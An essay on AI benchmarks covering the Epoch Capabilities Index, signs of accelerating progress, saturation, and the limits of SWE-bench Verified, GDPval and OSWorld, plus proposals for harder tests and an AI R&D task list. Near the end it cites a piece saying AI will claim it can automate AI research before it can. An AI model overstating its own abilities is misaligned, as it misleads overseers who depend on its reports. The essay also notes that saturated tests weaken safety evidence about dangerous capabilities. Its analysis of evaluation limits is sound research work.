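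The ECI's S-curve makes a rise from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 95% to 98%. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for about eight times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and Lewis notes that it fits the data about as well ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864). He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since it mostly affects small gaps between models and leaves the broad trend unchanged.

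His more serious worry is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers began to release reasoning models. Lewis found that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The formula is supposed to separate steeper benchmarks from faster progress, but it can do so only if all benchmarks have the same shape of curve. METR's time horizon may have a similar flaw, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress appears to speed up near the point where the two sets meet. If so, the agreement between the two metrics would be weak evidence, and one would expect to see no bend on WeirdML, because it is a single benchmark.

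One way to test this is to look at a single benchmark throughout, so that there is no join. On OTIS Mock AIME the best published score in Epoch's data went from 1% in March 2023 to 7% in April 2024 and 84% in April 2025. Inverting the S-curve turns a score $s$ into

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b),$$

which rises by about 2.0 over the first 13 months and 4.2 over the next 12. The benchmark's slope cancels out of the comparison, so the pace roughly doubled on this test too. (The 1% is a rounded figure close to the floor, which makes the first number rough, but rounding alone can't remove the difference.)

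So joining benchmarks together probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration. The calculation doesn't rule out the other half of the objection, because OTIS Mock AIME is itself a reasoning test and may suit reasoning models. Lewis calls his explanation "far from conclusive" and notes that steeper slopes are also compatible with a real speed-up. On this evidence, progress in mathematics and coding very likely accelerated in 2024, but the exact factor and whether it applies to AI abilities in general remain uncertain.

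Ho and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and that people's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the scale leaves out. They estimate that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people felt the opposite. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, or that the sparse data on early models are misleading. In a discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, someone replying on Epoch's behalf argues that the index is better suited than time horizons to tracking the general pace of progress, but grants that it has no human baseline and no score that would mark artificial general intelligence.

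### Do the scores reflect one underlying ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Lewis accepts this as partial support for a general sense of "more capable". But the correlation could also arise because a company with more money, data and staff can work on mathematics, coding and vision all at once. Its models would then lead on every test even if the skills were unrelated.

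If the correlation comes from one underlying ability, a model with a higher ECI should also do better on a task that nobody has trained for, but it might not if the cause is breadth of effort. WeirdML offers some evidence for each explanation. Models kept improving on it although its setting wasn't a focus of training, but they showed none of the extra speed seen in mathematics and coding.

Ho and colleagues found clear signs of specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In May 2026 Alexander Barry of Epoch AI again found that Claude models scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A single number doesn't show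 these differences, so someone choosing a model for coding should look at coding scores.

The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. They would prefer to use results on individual questions, but only averages are available for many benchmarks. They also suggest that users with a particular purpose give more weight to the benchmarks they trust.

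### What happens when models solve every hard test?

An index can extend the useful life of old benchmarks, but it can't measure capability beyond the range of its hardest benchmark. Once models score close to 100% on that benchmark, their scores give only a lower bound on their capability.

METR's time horizons already have this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of METR's tasks, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper bound of 60. Globaia reports that the best models had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but repeats METR's caution that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

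Safety decisions often depend on the upper limit of a model's abilities, because a developer wants evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous. A low score on a hard test used to provide that evidence. When Opus 4.6 reached the top of the relevant tests, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no. Their judgement is useful evidence, but it is much harder for outsiders to check than a failed test.

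The scale isn't reliable just below the limit either. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, but warned that these difficulty estimates were probably too high. Almost every model had scored near zero on those benchmarks, and it is hard to tell from scores on the flat part of the S-curve how far away the steep part is. On FrontierMath Tier 4, models went from near-zero scores to saturation in less than a year.

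## Why can scores exceed real-world usefulness, and how are harder benchmarks designed?

### What SWE-bench Verified leaves out

Even without invalid tasks or contamination, SWE-bench Verified would cover only a small part of a programmer's job. Brand and Denain described its 500 tasks in their 2025 review. The people who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of them. The human fixes are short too, averaging 5 changed lines in the quickest group and 14 in the next. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and reorganisation of existing code 4%.

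The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain don't draw strong conclusions from so few tasks, and METR's engineers may not have known the projects well.

The tasks also come from a narrow range of code. Django alone supplies nearly half of them, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. The reports are less typical of current work because they are old. One, from 2019, is about moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3.

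Much of this follows from the rules that make the benchmark reliable. Requiring each fix to have changed the project's tests favours small, isolated bugs. Screening out unclear reports also removed some problems that a programmer with more context could have solved. Real requests are often vague, so working out what someone wants is part of the job, and the screening removed most of it.

Brand and Denain said saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium problems in Python projects on their own, but would not show that they can design systems, build new features or work in private code they have never seen.

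Later results mostly support this reading. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified at its release in June 2026 (van Weelie, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). It scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, a test from Cognition that judges demanding coding tasks by production standards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. GPT-5.5, which scores around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, scored 5.7% on FrontierCode.

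Their worry about unfamiliar code may have been too strong. The payments company Stripe says that Fable 5 did five months of engineering work in days in a Ruby codebase with 50 million lines. This is a customer's testimonial, not a measurement. Still, coding agents in 2026 can clearly do more than short Python fixes, though a high score on SWE-bench Verified could not have shown that.

### Why the economy has changed less than the scores

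*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, makes the secondary point that researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve when they chose their tests. In 2016, people working on language models rarely thought of AI as doing economically useful work, so they may have deliberately built simple tests as cheap proxies for real tasks.

This can't explain the results on GDPval, which OpenAI built to cover realistic work from 44 occupations. Anson Ho uses it as his main example in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Hundreds of experts worked on the tasks, and Ho thinks the project probably cost millions of dollars. Models matched the human experts soon after GDPval's release, yet he saw only muted effects on the economy. He blames the need to run tests quickly and regularly, which restricts benchmarks to clean tasks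 with a clear end. He compares this to searching under a streetlight because it is easiest to look there.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined GDPval and two similar tests in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Work covered | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
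| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video and similar projects | 29 hours | 4% |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores measure different things. On GDPval, expert judges preferred the model's work to a professional's or called it a tie on 74% of tasks. On APEX-Agents, a language model checks the answers against a list of required facts.

All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of outputs. The model can't ask the client a question or respond to feedback, and it needn't consider the company's policies or strategy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files the task requires. APEX-Agents adds clutter, such as duplicate files and unrelated half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham therefore think saturation would change how people work but wouldn't show that AI can do their whole jobs. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more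 on planning, delegating and checking.

The tests also miss many kinds of work. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, the most of any benchmark for AI agents, and the benchmarks in that comparison together cover 56.5%.

But muted economic effects are only weak evidence that a test is unrealistic, because companies need time to adopt a technology. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, similarly argued in an Epoch AI podcast that even if progress had stopped at GPT-4, people would have needed a while to work out how to use it everywhere.

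### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld tests whether models can operate a computer. Each of its 361 tasks gives the model an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The model controls the mouse and keyboard through Python code, and the evaluator checks only the final state of the machine. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The median task takes six steps.

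Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, the model can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of code. Claude Sonnet 4 installed a spreadsheet package even though its scaffold included no tool for running code. This works for a user who just wants the spreadsheet filled, but a higher score may then come from better programming, which won't help with software that can't be controlled with code. Ho notes that METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures.

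About 10% of the tasks contain serious errors. In one, the instruction asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the scoring program also requires noon as the time on both days. Another asks the model to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet and accepts any reduction, however extreme. Many other instructions are merely ambiguous. Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether a request to "align" a text box was too unclear to be fair. (It could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it.)

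Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. A July 2025 release changed most of the instructions, and the maintainers later changed about another 10%. If these corrections removed obstacles, a later model may score higher without being better. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which can also change.

The best models scored almost 70% when Epoch wrote its review. By August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official figures. If a tenth of the tasks are still invalid, scores shouldn't rise much further, although lenient scoring could raise them.

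The same group, XLANG Lab, has since built OSWorld 2.0. It has 108 tasks, each taking a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's hub. A table in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows that the average task has gone from under 30 steps to over 250, and that most tasks now require information from at least two applications or services. The designers also host 31 websites themselves, which should avoid some of the problems with live ones.

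Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that a model passes, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it passes all of them. Epoch's chart shows the strict score. The first row below comes from the abstract of *OSWorld2.0* and the rest from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*:

| System | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
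| Claude Opus 4.8 (at launch) | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

These results aren't a fair ranking. Anthropic's run of Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on an offline subset, and Simular helped create the benchmark on which it reports its own score. Benchmarks with long tasks also have fewer of them, which makes scores less precise. With 108 tasks, the standard error on a strict score of 41.7% is nearly 5 points.

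The gap between the two columns is still informative. Fable 5.1 gets full marks on the 41.7% of tasks it completes, so its average on the others must be

$$\frac{77.9 - 41.7}{100 - 41.7} \approx 62\%.$$

It typically gets well over halfway through the tasks it fails. How useful that is depends on how easily someone can find and finish the missing part. Speed also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

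### Four ways to make a test harder

OSWorld 2.0 mainly makes the tasks longer, which is one of four options in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Classic reasoning tests use only text, are easy to grade, take a human expert at most a few hours, and contain problems that experts can solve better than AI. The post's advice is to give up at least one of these features and accept the extra cost.

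Adding images to a benchmark can take little effort. At a staff retreat, people from Epoch laid out the parts of some IKEA furniture and gave models the manual. They asked which step each part first appears in, and the top models were right about 40% of the time.

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch has been developing MirrorCode, a benchmark with longer tasks, with METR. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run without limit. Designers can make the task harder by choosing bigger programs, from simple utilities to software with millions of lines. Models have already rebuilt a program originally written in about 16,000 lines of C. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls the guess extremely speculative.

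MirrorCode therefore relaxes the time limit but keeps the clear specification. A model can always check its program's output against the original's, while few employees can check their work this way. Success on it would be strong evidence that a model can handle large software projects with exact requirements, but much weaker evidence that it can handle projects where people are still deciding what they want.

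Benchmark designers can also accept outputs that are hard to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. The *RIP* post suggests trying the same with law reviews, short-story contests and prizes for research papers. Adamczewski thinks human grading is becoming more practical as benchmarks get smaller. If a single run costs tens of thousands of dollars, paying someone to examine the result adds relatively little to the cost.

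Finally, designers can set problems that no human has solved. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but whose proposed solutions a program can check. Burnham argues that a success matters even if it is no evidence of ability on other tasks, because a mathematician already wants each answer. The main difficulty is finding interesting problems with solutions a computer can verify. Optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, are similar because results can exceed the human record.

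### Trying AI on one's own work

Ho suggests giving up some rigour and regularly trying AI on tasks that people already do for a living. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from Epoch:

- Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. Ho gave a 10% chance of success on the first try by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.
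- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback with around forty comments, he still preferred to start again from scratch. He gave a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and 50% by around late 2028 or early 2029.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter site. It transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. His forecast was 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

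Ho finds writing an article easier than building the interface, but he expects AI to take longer to learn to write one. Even if AI could do all three tasks, it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace him, because he would move on to other work. He thinks people who equate a job with a few known tasks will expect automation too soon.

In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch tested six newer models on real tasks from the institute and described the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI. This is fairly direct evidence that even the models with the highest benchmark scores can't yet do an employee's work at Epoch. They could still be useful there, since a draft can fall short of that standard and still save time.

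### Denain, Kwon and Ho's task list for AI research

A few tasks from one institute can't represent a whole field. In their O\*NET proposal, published through Epoch AI, Denain, Kwon and Ho try to list all the tasks involved in AI research and development at a leading company. They chose this field because many experts think automating it would greatly speed up AI progress.

Forecasters usually rely on indirect measures. Some extend the trend in computing power, but have to guess how much computing power would match a top researcher. Others extend the trend in METR's time horizons. METR's tasks include work like fine-tuning a small model, but leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

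The O\*NET database is too vague to help. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

Denain, Kwon and Ho drew up over sixty tasks from a literature review and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. Each category has inputs and outputs. In "Run", for example, the input might be a finished benchmark with its software, and the output a set of results. The tasks in "Run" are divided into three parts: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service for users reliable. The researchers split a task further if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also went into more detail where the work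 requires research judgement, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it.

Their ratings of current AI on each task have these meanings:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a human mostly drives |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task while a human supervises and approves |
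| 5 | Works with little or no human involvement |

Such a list would show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. Companies could also survey their researchers about each task, or sort records of how staff use AI into the same categories. If the ratings became more objective, forecasters could extrapolate the share of automated tasks.

That share could be misleading, because it counts every task equally, however long each one takes. Suppose AI did 54 of 60 tasks instantly. The work would go ten times as fast if the other six had taken up 10% of researchers' time, but only twice as fast if they had taken up half. A separate proposal, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, could help, because its 14 metrics include how researchers divide their time. They also include staff surveys, controlled experiments and the share of research spending that goes to capital.

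Denain, Kwon and Ho also acknowledge that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. They add that some tasks, such as writing memos, may disappear if AI systems share results in another way, and that future AI might do research so differently that a list based on human work would miss the important changes. For now, the proposal is most useful as a check on what other measures leave out, and it can't yet show how close full automation is. Epoch's David Owen and Lynette Bye answered that question in October 2026 with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise," the subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* on Epoch AI's newsletter site.

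### Is saturation a crisis?

In the podcast, Ho presented Burnham and Adamczewski with the pessimistic case that a good benchmark can cost millions of dollars and models may saturate it before it is finished. Both replied that although harder tests cost more, information about more powerful AI is also worth more. Adamczewski said that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would have something extremely valuable. He guesses that AI already makes him about twice as fast at building benchmarks, though he is very unsure of the number. Burnham recommends releasing a few difficult tasks early and changing course if models solve them.

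Burnham went further and said that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", because even a test that models solve on its release day shows what they can do. MirrorCode supports this view, since models solved many of its early tasks during development and people learned from this how far the models had come. But the argument doesn't help with safety decisions that rely on a model failing a test.

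Spending more on harder tasks of the same self-contained kind also won't remove the limits that Brand and Burnham found. Burnham thinks people can keep building informative tests, provided they don't read a high score as proof that AI can do a whole job. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), he proposes starting with large questions about AI's abilities and economic effects, then building benchmarks that help answer them.

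Burnham and Adamczewski disagree more about why scores have misled people. Burnham thinks people expected too much. Good results on GPQA showed that models could answer self-contained science questions, and he sees the huge investment in AI and its growing revenue as signs that such progress did matter. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected a model that got half of GPQA right to affect the economy far more than such models did. He thinks long, complicated work may be inherently hard to fit into a test, so designers will keep overestimating what their next benchmark shows.

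Hong's results fit Adamczewski's view better, at least for deciding how much work to hand over to a model. Brand and Burnham suggest building tests around more complete pieces of work, under the messy conditions of a real workplace.
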